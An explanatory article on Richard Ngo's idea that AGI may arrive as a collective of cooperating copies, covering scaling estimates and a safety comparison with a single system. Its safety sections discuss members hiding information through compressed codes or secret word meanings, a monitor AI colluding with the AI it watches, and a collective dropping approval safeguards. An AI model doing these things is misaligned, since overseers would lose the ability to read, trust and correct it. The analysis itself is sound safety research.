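# AGIs as collectives: Richard Ngo's argument that superintelligence may arrive as a population of cooperating copies

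## What Ngo means by a collective AGI

A collective AGI is a group of AI systems, each of them generally intelligent, that work together much as a group of people does. AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020) named the idea in *AGIs as collectives*. The post appeared on 22 May 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, as part of a sequence titled "Shaping safer goals". Ngo asked what changes if advanced AI is a group of systems rather than the single, very capable system that safety researchers had mostly pictured and tried to make safe. He told a commenter that his main intention was to describe "a way the world might be", and most of the post consists of definitions and comparisons.

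An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that reaches human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, including ones that nobody specifically trained it for. Superintelligence is a much higher standard of performance. In *AGI safety from first principles*, his longer report from September 2020, Ngo calls a system superintelligent if it does better than all of humanity could by coordinating globally without help from other advanced AI. This definition doesn't specify how many separate AIs the system contains.

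In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also deliberately leave open exactly where an individual ends and a collective begins, which is the distinction Ngo's post is about. They define an AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in roughly a tenth of the time. They set the bar that high to avoid having to draw the line between individual and collective, since a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances running in parallel.

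### Two routes to a collective

Developers might train many agents together from the start, and in 2020 Ngo gave this a "reasonably high probability". If those agents cooperate, the group will be able to do more than any one of them, and it may then be useful to think of the whole group as one AGI.

The other route doesn't require multi-agent training. A laboratory that trains a single AGI will have strong incentives to run many copies of it, because many copies do more useful work than one. If that work involves learning new things, the laboratory will also want the copies to communicate, so that each can use what the others have learned. The laboratory will then have a collective, even if it didn't intend to build one. This route seems more likely than the first, which depends on developers using a particular training method, because software is easy to copy however it was trained.

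Ngo looks at the group as well as its members because of how humans came to dominate the planet. Chimpanzees faced millions of humans who had built up knowledge over generations of culture, and who were together far more intelligent than any one person. No single human was clever enough to take over the world, so testing early humans one at a time would have shown little sign that humans could do it together.

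Collective intelligence explains only part of the difference between humans and apes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) grants that civilisation would be impossible without humanity's advantage in collective intelligence, but points out that many distinctly human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, while ants live in large, well-ordered societies without them. He credits much of the difference to the individual human brain. Ngo can accept this, since the members of his collective are generally intelligent before they start to cooperate. The chimpanzee comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from culture and how much from the brain that made culture possible.

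### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Ngo first wrote "population AGI" and later changed it to "collective AGI" to match the usage of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, though the older term still appears in several sentences of the post. Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. His simplest example is a human brain emulation on fast hardware, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon if it ran at ten thousand times normal speed. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by at least as much as humans are smarter than elephants or dolphins. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across a wide range of subjects.

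Firms, academic communities and whole countries already have collective intelligence to some degree. They can increase it by adding members, improving them or organising them better. Collective *super*intelligence would take far more than a 50% increase in the world's population. Bostrom illustrates it with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If at least one person in every ten billion is a scientist of Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth's seven quadrillion people would include at least 700,000 such scientists at once.

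700,000 Einsteins might not do 700,000 times the work of one. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on this chapter, PhilGoetz reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had probably grown by about as much. On those figures, total output had hardly changed, and he blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and one questioned whether science cut back to its size in the 1700s would keep up today's pace. The counts came from a comment and the explanations are hard to tell apart, so this is weak evidence against MegaEarth, but it is a reason not to assume that a group's intelligence grows in proportion to its size.

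Collectives do best on problems that split into parts which people can solve and check separately. In an example from the same reading-group notes, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner. Bostrom suspects that some problems do not split at all, and he tentatively lists strategic thinking and certain scientific breakthroughs among them. This complicates Ngo's later comparison of a collective with a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work, because he has in mind scientific research and strategic decisions in particular. If Bostrom is right, there may be single systems that no loosely connected collective can match.

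Ngo's term is narrower than Bostrom's because every member must be an AGI. Bostrom requires only "smaller intellects", which need not be general, and his MegaEarth has no AI on it. But Ngo's term is also wider, because a collective AGI does not have to be superintelligent. Ten copies of a human-level system working together would count.

### Modules, services and members

Ngo distinguishes a collective AGI from two other arrangements in which many parts work together. The first is a single AGI made of several modules that developers train end to end, meaning all at once and toward one objective. The second is Comprehensive AI Services, the model Drexler (2019) set out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler treats the tasks that AI systems perform, such as language translation, as services. Some services can develop new ones,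 so the range of tasks they cover can keep growing. Agents are one class of product among others in his account, and the system as a whole can reach a superintelligent level without containing any general, superintelligent agent.

| | Single AGI with modules | Comprehensive AI Services | Collective AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | All parts together, on one objective | Different services on different tasks | Each member on its own behaviour; cooperation emerges because it suits the members |
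| Likeness of the parts | Different modules for different functions | Different services for different tasks | Fairly similar, perhaps identical at first |
| Ability of one part alone | Not general | Not general | General |
| Large-scale goals in one part | Not expected | Not expected | Possible |

Generality probably matters most among these four features. Unlike a translation service, a member that can do almost anything can change roles when the work changes, as a person in a small company might. Ngo wrote that members *might* each have arbitrarily large-scale goals, but he did not predict that they would.

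The similarity of the members may be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues trace the collective intelligence of human organisations to two main sources: people work in parallel, and people specialise, which lets a varied group do things that a uniform one cannot. Copies of one AI can clearly work in parallel. Genewein and colleagues list as an open question how far a uniform group of language models could gain the benefits of specialisation, even with different instructions for each.

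The training feature fits agents trained together better than copies of a finished AGI, since the original AGI may well have had a single objective and a central training run. Cooperation can emerge during training when developers train many agents together, but copies have to develop it in deployment. The copies still differ from modules because nobody has trained *the group* as a unit. A developer could do so later, though, which would make the definition less clear.

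### Patchwork AGI

Ngo pictures individual AGIs being developed first and then forming a group. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may instead first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that are not AGIs individually but achieve general ability by combining their skills. Their example is a financial analysis that no agent in the network could produce alone. One agent coordinates the job. It sends a second agent to search for market news and company filings, a third to extract revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth to run code that analyses the trends. The coordinator then writes up the result.

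This account openly draws on Drexler, and its economics resemble his. A top model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and progress comes from better routing of work among them. Some of the humans in such a network might also be specialists, doing narrow jobs that the agents assign.

A laboratory that copies an AGI, as in Ngo's collective, knows that it has one because it can test the original, but a patchwork might pass the threshold without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose watching for networks that routinely solve problems that none of their members could solve alone, across a broad enough range of fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data.

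A patchwork is more likely to arrive first if individual models stay patchy for longer. Tomašev and colleagues cited one sign of this patchiness: most models had time horizons below three hours on software work. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes about half the time. If single models improve faster, a network of narrower models has less time to reach AGI before them, and Ngo's order of events looks more likely to be right.

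### Where one AI ends and several begin

All of this assumes that AIs can be counted, which Donald Hobson questioned in a comment on Ngo's post. He wrote that some cases are clearly one AI and some are clearly a population, but many in between are a mixture, just as some icy bodies in the solar system are neither clearly planets nor clearly something else. His example was iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal in which developers train an AI to imitate a person who can consult the AI's previous version, then repeat the step many times. The result is a single imitator, perhaps a single neural network, but if every imitation were perfect, it would do the work of an exponentially large number of people consulting one another.

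Hobson suggested two ways to clarify the idea. One is to ask whether the AIs have different final goals, so that it makes sense to model their interactions as a game between players. The other is to cut every cable between two sets of computers. If both sets still show optimisation behaviour, meaning that they steer toward some outcome, there was more than one AI.

These two tests give different answers for the case at the centre of Ngo's post. If a thousand copies of an AGI all want the same outcome, they are many AIs by the cable test, because each half would carry on if the cables between them were cut. By the goal test they are one AI, because they share the same final goal. The cable test suits Ngo's purpose better, since he counts something as a member if it is intelligent by itself. It also sensibly treats an AGI made of modules as a single AI, because the part that plans and the part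 that perceives would probably not achieve much if separated.

Hobson also set out a scale of how closely two AIs can be related. He imagined agents that each have a neural network and a block of memory, which the network rewrites at every step. Two agents might be identical bit for bit, or one might be a later state of the other. They might share a network and some earlier memory, or only the network. In more distant relationships, one network was produced by further training the other, or both were trained from a common ancestor. The most distant agents share only an architecture and a training environment, then only an architecture, and finally not even an architecture.

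On the scale from identical to very different agents, Ngo's copies start at the identical end. They move a little way along it as soon as they read different things, because their memories diverge while the network stays the same. Agents that developers train side by side could be much less alike, and Ngo's phrase "fairly homogeneous" has to cover both cases. A patchwork of specialists from different companies would mostly lie near the far end. The scale measures how alike the agents are but doesn't determine how many there are, since two identical copies on separate machines still pass the cable test.

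Ngo concedes part of Hobson's point in a footnote to his September 2020 report. He writes that the distinction may not always make sense, because a single AGI could contain modules that are very intelligent in their own right. But he thinks an AGI is unlikely to have hundreds or thousands of modules that are each generally intelligent, so he expects the distinction to be useful in practice.

That answer is reasonable for a system that starts as one AI whose parts become more capable, but it is weaker for a system that starts as many AIs and becomes more integrated. Bostrom thought that a sufficiently integrated collective might become "a unified intellect", one large mind rather than an assemblage of small ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a mechanism that could push copies in that direction. Instances of the same network can pool even their raw learning signal by averaging the changes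 that each one's experience would make to the network. If a developer trained a whole team of AGI copies this way and rewarded only their joint result, the system would be a single AGI in how it was trained but a collective in the abilities of its parts, a combination Ngo thought unlikely.

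## How copies could add up to superintelligence

Ngo expects developers to deploy superintelligence as a collective AGI by default. He explains why in the "Superintelligence" chapter of his September 2020 report, which describes qualitatively how AI could get from human level to far beyond it. A developer trains one AGI and copies it. The copies divide up problems too hard for any one of them, and they coordinate well because the skills that make them general also help them work together. They learn from one another, so their discoveries accumulate. Some do AI research, which improves the next generation of AIs. Ngo argues for some of these steps in detail, but supports others mostly by pointing out that humans have managed something similar.

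### How many copies

Copying has the strongest support. A copy has all the skills and knowledge of the original, whereas every new person must spend decades learning. Ngo argues that running a copy should take far less compute than training did, because developers usually train an AI by running many copies of it at once, much faster than real work would require. A developer who can train an AI this way therefore already has the hardware to put many copies to work.

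Some invented round numbers illustrate this. Suppose training takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations over 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. The hardware must then perform 10²⁰ operations a second. If one copy working at human speed needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same hardware can run 100,000 copies as soon as training ends. Running one copy for a year would take about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly one thirty-thousandth of the number used in training.

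In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how many such workers OpenAI could run on its existing hardware. They calculated that its models generated about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so by that measure OpenAI had 80 million workers. But GPT-5, its main model at the time, used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the number to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Combining the two methods, Denain and colleagues settled on about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. When they divided OpenAI's computing power by 10¹⁵ operations a second, a rough figure for the human brain, they got about 100,000.

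Ngo sets a very high bar for superintelligence. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) measures AIs against people who have a time limit. A "1-hour AGI" beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get an hour for each. For superintelligence he adds the size of the group, and typically has in mind a "(1 year, 8 billion)-AGI", which would beat eight billion people working together for a year. Those people would outnumber seven million copies working at human level and human speed by more than a thousand to one. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories have a staff of only about 10,000. The copies would outnumber them by 700 to one, so a collective could dominate AI research long before it could match humanity.

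The gap in numbers may not last. Emberson and Roodman report on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Josh You estimates on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. If both rates held, and OpenAI used all the growth to run more workers of the same ability, 7 million would become 8 billion in about two years. These workers could do only what AI could do in 2025, though, and a laboratory might well prefer fewer, better ones.

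In 2023, Ngo put less weight on the number of copies. He left it out of his definition because he expected the hard part to be getting an AI to do a task at all. He thought an AI that could do the task would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's compute.

### Splitting the work

More copies help with a hard problem only if they can divide it. In the 2020 report, Ngo observes that copying an AI lets its owner apply it to more tasks but doesn't by itself extend the range of tasks it can do. He expects AGIs to change this by breaking difficult tasks into easier subtasks, as people do, but says little about how often that will work. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he makes the stronger claim that even projects that take people many years, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, almost always split into subtasks that don't require the full context, though he grants that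 the context often helps humans.

A comment on that post describes a kind of work that is hard to split. The commenter had helped to design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, they had developed concepts specific to that device and could immediately list how a weaker laser would affect the rest of the design. Ngo replied that his framework already counts a month of lidar research as a month-long task. That is a fair defence of the framework, but it doesn't make the work easier to split. If one mind needs a month to understand a device, thirty copies probably can't do it in a day. Copying is more useful afterwards, because the developer can duplicate the copy that understands the device, along with its memory, and have thirty experts at once.

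Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the most that extra copies can speed up a job when part of it has to be done in sequence. If that part is a fraction *s* of the work and *N* copies share the rest perfectly, they finish 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times faster than one copy would. With a tenth of the work in sequence, ten copies are 5.3 times faster, a hundred are 9.2 times faster, and no number of copies can be more than ten times faster. If such a project would take one copy a year, it would still take all 100,000 copies from the example above more than five weeks.

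Faster thinking doesn't run into this limit, because it shortens the sequential part too. A copy that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person does a year's thinking in about nine hours. It still has to wait for outside events it can't speed up, such as a chemical reaction or a customer's reply. Faster copies also need more hardware, so machines that run 100,000 copies at human speed could run only 100 at 1,000 times that speed, provided the chips can run a single copy that fast.

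Speed is part of the report's case for superintelligence, but *AGIs as collectives* has no heading for it in its comparison of a collective with a single system. Ngo notes in the report that transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons. An AI that thought four million times faster than a person would get through a year's thinking in eight seconds. But signal speed alone doesn't determine how fast an AI thinks, because a neural network on a chip may need a long series of operations for each step of reasoning, and Ngo's figure doesn't account for how many.

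In a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo asked the host to imagine what 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists, working 1,000 times faster, could do after the equivalent of 500 or 1,000 years. At that speed, 500 years of work would take six months. Ngo admitted that they would find it harder to engage with the outside world. His example also speeds up their computers, which removes another likely source of delay.

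### Working together and learning from each other

Ngo accepts that coordination problems could limit a collective. But he argues that coordination depends on skills such as using language and working out what others are thinking, and that AGIs should surpass humans at these for much the same reasons as at other skills. This argument is more convincing for conversation than for large organisations, because a copy that learned everything alone may communicate very well and still have no practice in running a group of 100,000.

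The coordination skill Ngo stresses most is cultural learning, the ability to acquire knowledge from others and pass on one's own discoveries. It lets a group solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, and he credits it with the rise of civilisation over the last ten thousand years. He sees little reason to think that humans have reached the peak of this ability. Human history shows how much cultural learning can achieve, but the claim that AIs will be better at it is an extrapolation, as is any guess about how much better.

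Copies of one AGI may be easier to coordinate than people. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) notes that companies in many industries gain from being large, yet stop growing at some point. He attributes this to the cost of coordinating people, which rises faster than their number. Much of that cost comes from conflicts of interest. For example, employers have to monitor their staff, and people withhold information when sharing it would hurt them. Copies of one AGI that all serve the same person could simply ask each other for the truth. Dai concludes that companies run this way could grow much larger than today's, and that the most efficient arrangement might be for copies of one AGI to control the entire economy.

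Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that shared values would leave other coordination problems unsolved. In the large companies where he had worked, he didn't object to the company's plan, but it was too large and complex to understand easily. Dai suggested running each division almost as a separate company, under a chief executive who steps in only on the rare occasions when coordination is worthwhile. Shah came to think that conflicts of interest were a bigger problem than the ones he had raised. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that even people with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly.

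Dai brought the argument to Ngo in the comments on *AGIs as collectives*. Ngo expected differences in intelligence to matter more than coordination costs. He wrote that variation among humans already has huge effects and that variation among AGIs will presumably be much bigger. He also asked how people would know that an AGI was safe enough to be given all their resources, and pointed out that if every copy served one person, that person would in effect be a dictator. These are good reasons to doubt that one AGI will end up running a whole economy, but they don't count against the narrower claim that copies with shared values can cooperate easily. If that claim is true, it strengthens Ngo's case for collectives.

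### One larger mind or many copies

Ngo thinks a single mind uses a given amount of brainpower more efficiently than a group does. In *AGIs as collectives* he argues that doubling the size of one person's brain, an experiment nobody can run, would add far more intelligence than giving that person an ordinary partner, because an optimiser, in this case evolution, has shaped all the parts of one brain to work together. Similarly, in the AXRP interview he said he expects one neural network trained end to end to be much more efficient than many networks that try to cooperate.

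Collectives can still make sense because the costs fall at different times. A larger mind requires another expensive training run, while another copy of an existing mind needs only the hardware to run it. A developer can therefore train the best AGI it can afford and then copy it. The choice is harder during multi-agent training. Ngo notes that developers may then have to choose between making each AI more intelligent and running more copies so that they learn to cooperate in larger groups.

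Ngo thought that better data, more compute and better algorithms, which already drive progress, would probably give AIs a bigger advantage than replication, cultural learning and recursive improvement. He said so in reply to a reader whose draft summary of the 2020 report listed replication among the key advantages that would take AI beyond human level. He had concentrated on the last three because people had discussed them less. Superintelligence could therefore be *deployed* as a collective, as he predicted, even if most of its ability came from training the individual members.

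### AIs that improve AI research

Recursive improvement could make the members of the collective themselves more capable. Ngo expects AIs to improve the design and training of their successors, much as human researchers do now, with people contributing less and less. Earlier writers often pictured a single AI rewriting its own source code. Ngo finds this misleading for neural networks because they get almost all their intelligence from training, and an AI that edited its own network directly would be attempting something like brain surgery.

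AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, so the beginning of this process is no longer hypothetical. It is much less clear whether each improvement will be large enough to produce the next. Max Daniel, commenting on Ngo's report, raised the problem that ideas get harder to find, which would mean each advance takes more research than the last. Another commenter complained that Ngo never states a rate of improvement. This is a serious gap, because his description fits both a process that speeds up research by a few per cent and one that transforms it within months.

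Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the amount of AI labour separately from the range of tasks it can do. Earlier models add up all research effort into one number, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. They imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He divides research into tasks that all need doing, and defines capability as the share of them that AI can perform. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute, so increasing it has an effect like adding more automated researchers.

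If AI can perform only some of the tasks, human staff become the bottleneck on the rest. Let α be the share of tasks AI can perform, and let σ measure how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. Even an unlimited number of copies can raise research capacity to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the human staff could do alone. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, this limit is about 6 times when AI can perform half the tasks and about 370 times when it can perform 90%. The limit grows without bound as α approaches 1, so it would not constrain Ngo's copies if they could do everything human researchers do.

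Copies working in parallel would still duplicate some of each other's research, as human researchers do. In Tadepalli's model, progress therefore depends on research capacity raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as much research capacity would make progress only ten times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Historical data only allow λ to be estimated in combination with other quantities, so they can't yet show what a hundredfold increase in copies would achieve.

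This makes a large difference to forecasts based on research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a conservative scenario in which AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human effort, and an aggressive one in which it grows 25-fold a year. Even the conservative scenario multiplies effort by about ten million over the decade. With λ at 0.5, that would make progress roughly 3,000 times faster, again before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

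Tadepalli then asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. On his central estimates, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient, barely above the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling. He ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. In 80% of the simulations, efficiency was a tighter constraint than capability. The supply of AI labour may therefore limit progress more than the range of tasks AI can do, although the model counts better work on a task as part of that supply.

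The copies might also run short of compute for experiments, a limit that Tadepalli's model leaves out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek balanced staff against research compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when researchers can readily make up for a shortage of compute and 0 when they can't do so at all. Their simpler model gave 2.58, which would let extra copies achieve a great deal on existing hardware. A version in which experiments have to grow along with the largest models gave about zero, which would mean extra copies achieve nothing without more large experiments. The data are too thin to settle which version is right. There were 27 observations, each covering one company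 in one year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

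## Whether a collective would be safer than a single system

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo compares a collective AGI with a single AGI that can do as much high-level intellectual work as all the collective's members combined. Holding ability equal matters because a more capable system is likely to be more dangerous whatever form it takes. He then considers four properties: how well people can understand the system, how easily it can reorganise itself, how easily developers can give it new goals, and how strongly it pursues goals of its own.

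If a thousand members together match a single AGI, each member is much less capable than that AGI. A person might therefore be able to check one member's work but not the AGI's. Ngo doesn't include this among his four headings, but it could matter a lot to anyone supervising a collective, at least where the work splits into pieces that a person can judge.

### Interpretability

Ngo hopes that a collective will be easier to understand because its members need a standard "language" to pass information to each other. The modules of a single AGI may instead develop specialised signals that make sense only to them. Human language carries much less information than human thought, but a developer could let AIs exchange data at any rate. Ngo therefore suggests that restricting the rate might make the collective easier to interpret.

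Donald Hobson replied that limiting communication between members could make their messages easier or harder to interpret. If the members have one bit of really important information and gigabytes of slightly useful information, and can send only one bit, an observer knows that this bit is the important one. But a tight limit also gives the members a reason to compress their messages, and well-compressed data look like noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress them. Codebreakers often look for regular patterns, which good compression removes.

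Compressing the messages between members of a collective can make them unreadable to an outside observer. Suppose a member sends "done" half the time, "need help" a quarter of the time, and "found an error" and "stop" an eighth of the time each. Using two bits for every message would take 2,000 bits per thousand messages. Using 0 for "done", 10 for "need help", 110 for "found an error" and 111 for "stop" would reduce the average to 1,750 bits. If the messages come in random order, each bit in the stream is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so an observer would need the codebook to read them.

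Hobson's objection is a good argument against relying on bandwidth alone. A developer could instead require plain English and allow enough bandwidth for it, though members that wanted to hide something could still agree on secret meanings for ordinary words. If the members are copies, the developer also has the same network and could ask a fresh copy to decode a message. That would work only if the fresh copy answered honestly and didn't need the sender's memories to understand the message.

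The members may send too many messages for people to read, even if each one is readable. If 1,000 members each sent 100 messages a day, reading them all at ten seconds each would take 35 people working eight hours a day. People may also understand the messages and still miss manipulation. A commenter on a later post of Ngo's pointed out that people have a fairly clear idea of what harmful manipulation of a human looks like, but don't know how to recognise it when one AI manipulates another. The messages also show only what passes between members. Each member is generally intelligent, so a lot of the reasoning that matters could happen inside it, where it is as hard to interpret as any other AI's reasoning.

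### Flexibility

Members of a collective need rules for working together, and Ngo thinks these rules help solve problems. The structure of a debate, for example, can make it easier or harder to find out which side is right. A collective could redesign its own rules to improve the flow of information. The modules of a single AGI, like the parts of one brain, probably work together more efficiently but are harder to rearrange, just as people find it much harder to improve their brains than their institutions.

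Hobson questioned the comparison with brains. He argued that many of the things that make a human brain hard to modify don't apply to an AI, and he saw no evidence that an AGI's internal structure must be hard to change, though he didn't know how hard it would be. Unlike a surgeon, an engineer can change one copy of a network, compare it with the original and delete it if the change did harm. So the difference is probably in how long a change takes and how much it costs. A collective can adopt a new rule as soon as its members have read it, while changing how a network's modules interact may take a lot of trial and error or another training run.

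Ngo doesn't say whether flexibility makes a collective safer. People could use it to add safeguards, such as requiring a second member to approve every important action, but the collective could also drop that rule if it slowed the work down. In the comments, Ngo lists the "desire and ability to self-improve" among the properties that make AGI dangerous, and a group that can redesign itself has more of that ability. So by his own standard, flexibility seems to make a collective less safe unless people keep control of the rules.

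### Fine-tunability

Ngo writes that a developer who wants to give a single AGI new goals can train it on a new objective in the same way as on the old one. A collective whose members were trained individually is harder to retrain because of credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each member contributed to a shared result. If a hundred members write a report together and it gets a poor mark, the developer can't tell from the mark alone which of them need to change.

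Ngo takes a more specific difficulty from a 2017 paper by Sunehag and colleagues on training agents as a team. When one agent starts to learn a new skill, it can get in the way of the others. This lowers the team's reward, so the agent learns to stop trying.

Here is an invented example with two agents that both receive the team's reward:

| | Partner keeps its old routine | Partner adapts |
|---|---|---|
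| **Agent uses its old skill** | 10 | 6 |
| **Agent tries the new skill** | 7 | 14 |

The two agents start with a reward of 10. The first agent tries the new skill and interferes with its partner, so the reward falls to 7. A typical training method compares each result with what the agent usually gets. Here the difference is −3, so training makes the agent less likely to use the skill again. The partner has no reason to adapt first either, because adapting alone would reduce the reward to 6. The pair stays at 10, although it could have reached 14.

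The team would eventually benefit if the agent kept using the skill. If the partner needed 20 rounds to adapt, the team would lose 60 points in total, then gain 4 points a round and make up the loss in another 15 rounds. But an agent that learns from each round separately will probably give up long before that. Measuring its contribution more accurately wouldn't help, because its first attempt at the skill really did lose the team 3 points.

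A single network has an advantage here because its usual training method, backpropagation, automatically divides the credit among the modules by calculating how a small change to each connection would affect the result. Backpropagation doesn't entirely remove the second difficulty, since a network that improves in small steps can also get stuck where every small step makes things worse.

Ngo thought the problem would be particularly relevant to a collective made by copying an AGI that had been trained alone, because methods for training groups might by then have fallen behind. But copying also offers a way round it, since the developer can retrain the original by itself, test it and replace all the copies. This should work well for changing each member's goals. It is less useful for fixing faults in how the members behave as a group, because the original might never show those faults on its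 own. The new copies might also have to relearn some of what the old ones had learned from each other.

### Agency

Ngo uses "agency" to mean how far a system pursues goals of its own, especially large and long-term ones. He calls agency "a tricky one" and thinks a collective is likely to have less of it than an equally intelligent single AGI, because members with different goals will push in different directions. But competition between members could also drive the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. For example, he says competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees, even if no company is trying to harm them. Developers may not know how to stop such competition within a collective if they can't easily retrain the group.

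Both effects can occur in the same group. As a rough picture, imagine 100 members who each push with a strength of 1, and whose efforts add up like forces. If they all push the same way, the total is 100. If they push in random directions, most of the effort cancels out and the total is typically about 10. Suppose instead that each member has its own aims but puts a strength of 0.3 into something they all want, such as more computing power. Those shares add up to 30, about three times the net effect of everything else the group does, so conflicting goals weaken a collective only where the goals actually conflict.

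Copies of a trained AGI may not conflict much with each other, because they start with the same goals. This is a problem for Ngo's argument, since copying is the more likely of his two routes to a collective. Copies might still come into conflict if they serve different users, or if each cares about its own success and not the others'. Agents that developers train side by side could differ more from the start.

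In comments on a draft of his 2020 report, Ngo and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, discussed whether the Europeans who conquered other peoples had formed one agent. Ngo later published many of the comments on the draft in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. European states had conflicting goals and fought each other during the conquests, and nobody directed the whole enterprise. The peoples they conquered still lost their land. Disagreement within a group therefore gives outsiders little protection if each member can gain at the outsiders' expense, whether or not the group counts as one agent.

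Adam Gleave, another AI safety researcher, commented that much depends on how well AGIs can collude. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report to which Gleave contributed, defines collusion as "undesirable cooperation". By that definition, an AI needs no special skill to collude. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an essay from 2026, explains that developers train AIs to coordinate on large coding projects, and that it is hard to restrict this ability to good purposes because coordination for bad purposes has much the same structure.

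The essay illustrates this with a trusted AI that monitors an untrusted one. The monitor cooperates with the humans if it reports an attempted break-in, and with the other AI if it keeps quiet. A reader objected that collusion has a clearer meaning, a *secret* agreement, and that developers could train AIs not to make such agreements. According to the reply, secrecy is indeed a useful test while humans remain more powerful than AIs, since the most worrying schemes would then have to be secret.

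The essay also recommends studying the ability to collude separately from the inclination to. The cooperative skills that Ngo expects to make the collective superintelligent would give its members the ability to collude, so its safety would have to come from their goals or from outside controls.

### What "safer" means

Wei Dai asked Ngo what he meant by "safer", which could mean that an AGI is less likely to cause an immediate catastrophe or that it makes a good long-term outcome more likely. Ngo answered that the main arguments for expecting AGI to be unsafe depend on properties such as agency, unbounded goals and a lack of interpretability. On his view, an AGI that has these properties to a lesser degree is safer because the arguments apply to it less well.

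Ngo raised two possible objections himself. Risk might not fall steadily as a property weakens, or it might not fall at all until the property drops below some threshold. He didn't worry much about either, because concepts such as agency were still too vague for anyone to know how risk varies with them. That vagueness seems to be an equally good reason to doubt his assumption that less agency means less risk, though he presented it as his view "for now".

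Dai disagreed more fundamentally. He thought there were many separate reasons to expect AI to go badly and that most types of AGI were probably unsafe, including those with little agency. In his view, at best a few very specific designs would be both feasible and safe, and some of those might have a lot of agency. He therefore saw no sense in calling an AGI safer just because it had less agency.

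A made-up example shows why Ngo and Dai could see the same change so differently. Suppose AGI could go wrong in five independent ways, each with a 50% chance. The chance of avoiding all five is about 3%. Removing one of them raises it to about 6%, which still leaves a 94% chance of disaster. If agency were the only danger, removing it would solve the problem. Ngo could defensibly use the word "safer" in both cases, but if Dai is right, a safer system could still be very likely to end in disaster. The example leaves out Dai's point that a safe design might *need* agency, in which case reducing it could do harm.

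Ngo replied that most of the other arguments for risk had received too little scrutiny to deserve much confidence. The thread then moved from collectives to who bore the burden of proof.

### Trusting one system and trusting a thousand copies

In January 2021 Ngo returned to the subject with a list of eight claims about AI safety in a world with several AGIs, four about training and four about deployment. One of the deployment claims was that AGIs will be deployed as collectives. A commenter argued that all four deployment claims were reasons for AI governance to consider many systems, but didn't require technical alignment research to do so. The commenter defined alignment as making sure that your AI isn't working against you. Other dangers might be more important, the commenter argued, but they wouldn't change how to solve this problem, just as a growing threat from biological weapons would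 be a reason to work on biosecurity, not to redefine AI research.

Ngo replied that someone might be confident that one AI system isn't working against them without being confident about 1,000 copies working together. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something dangerous on a given day, and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one of 1,000 does so is about 9.5%. But copies of the same network may well not fail independently. In the extreme case, all the copies share a flaw that shows up at the same time, so the daily chance of any failure stays at 1 in 10,000, but a failure would involve all 1,000.

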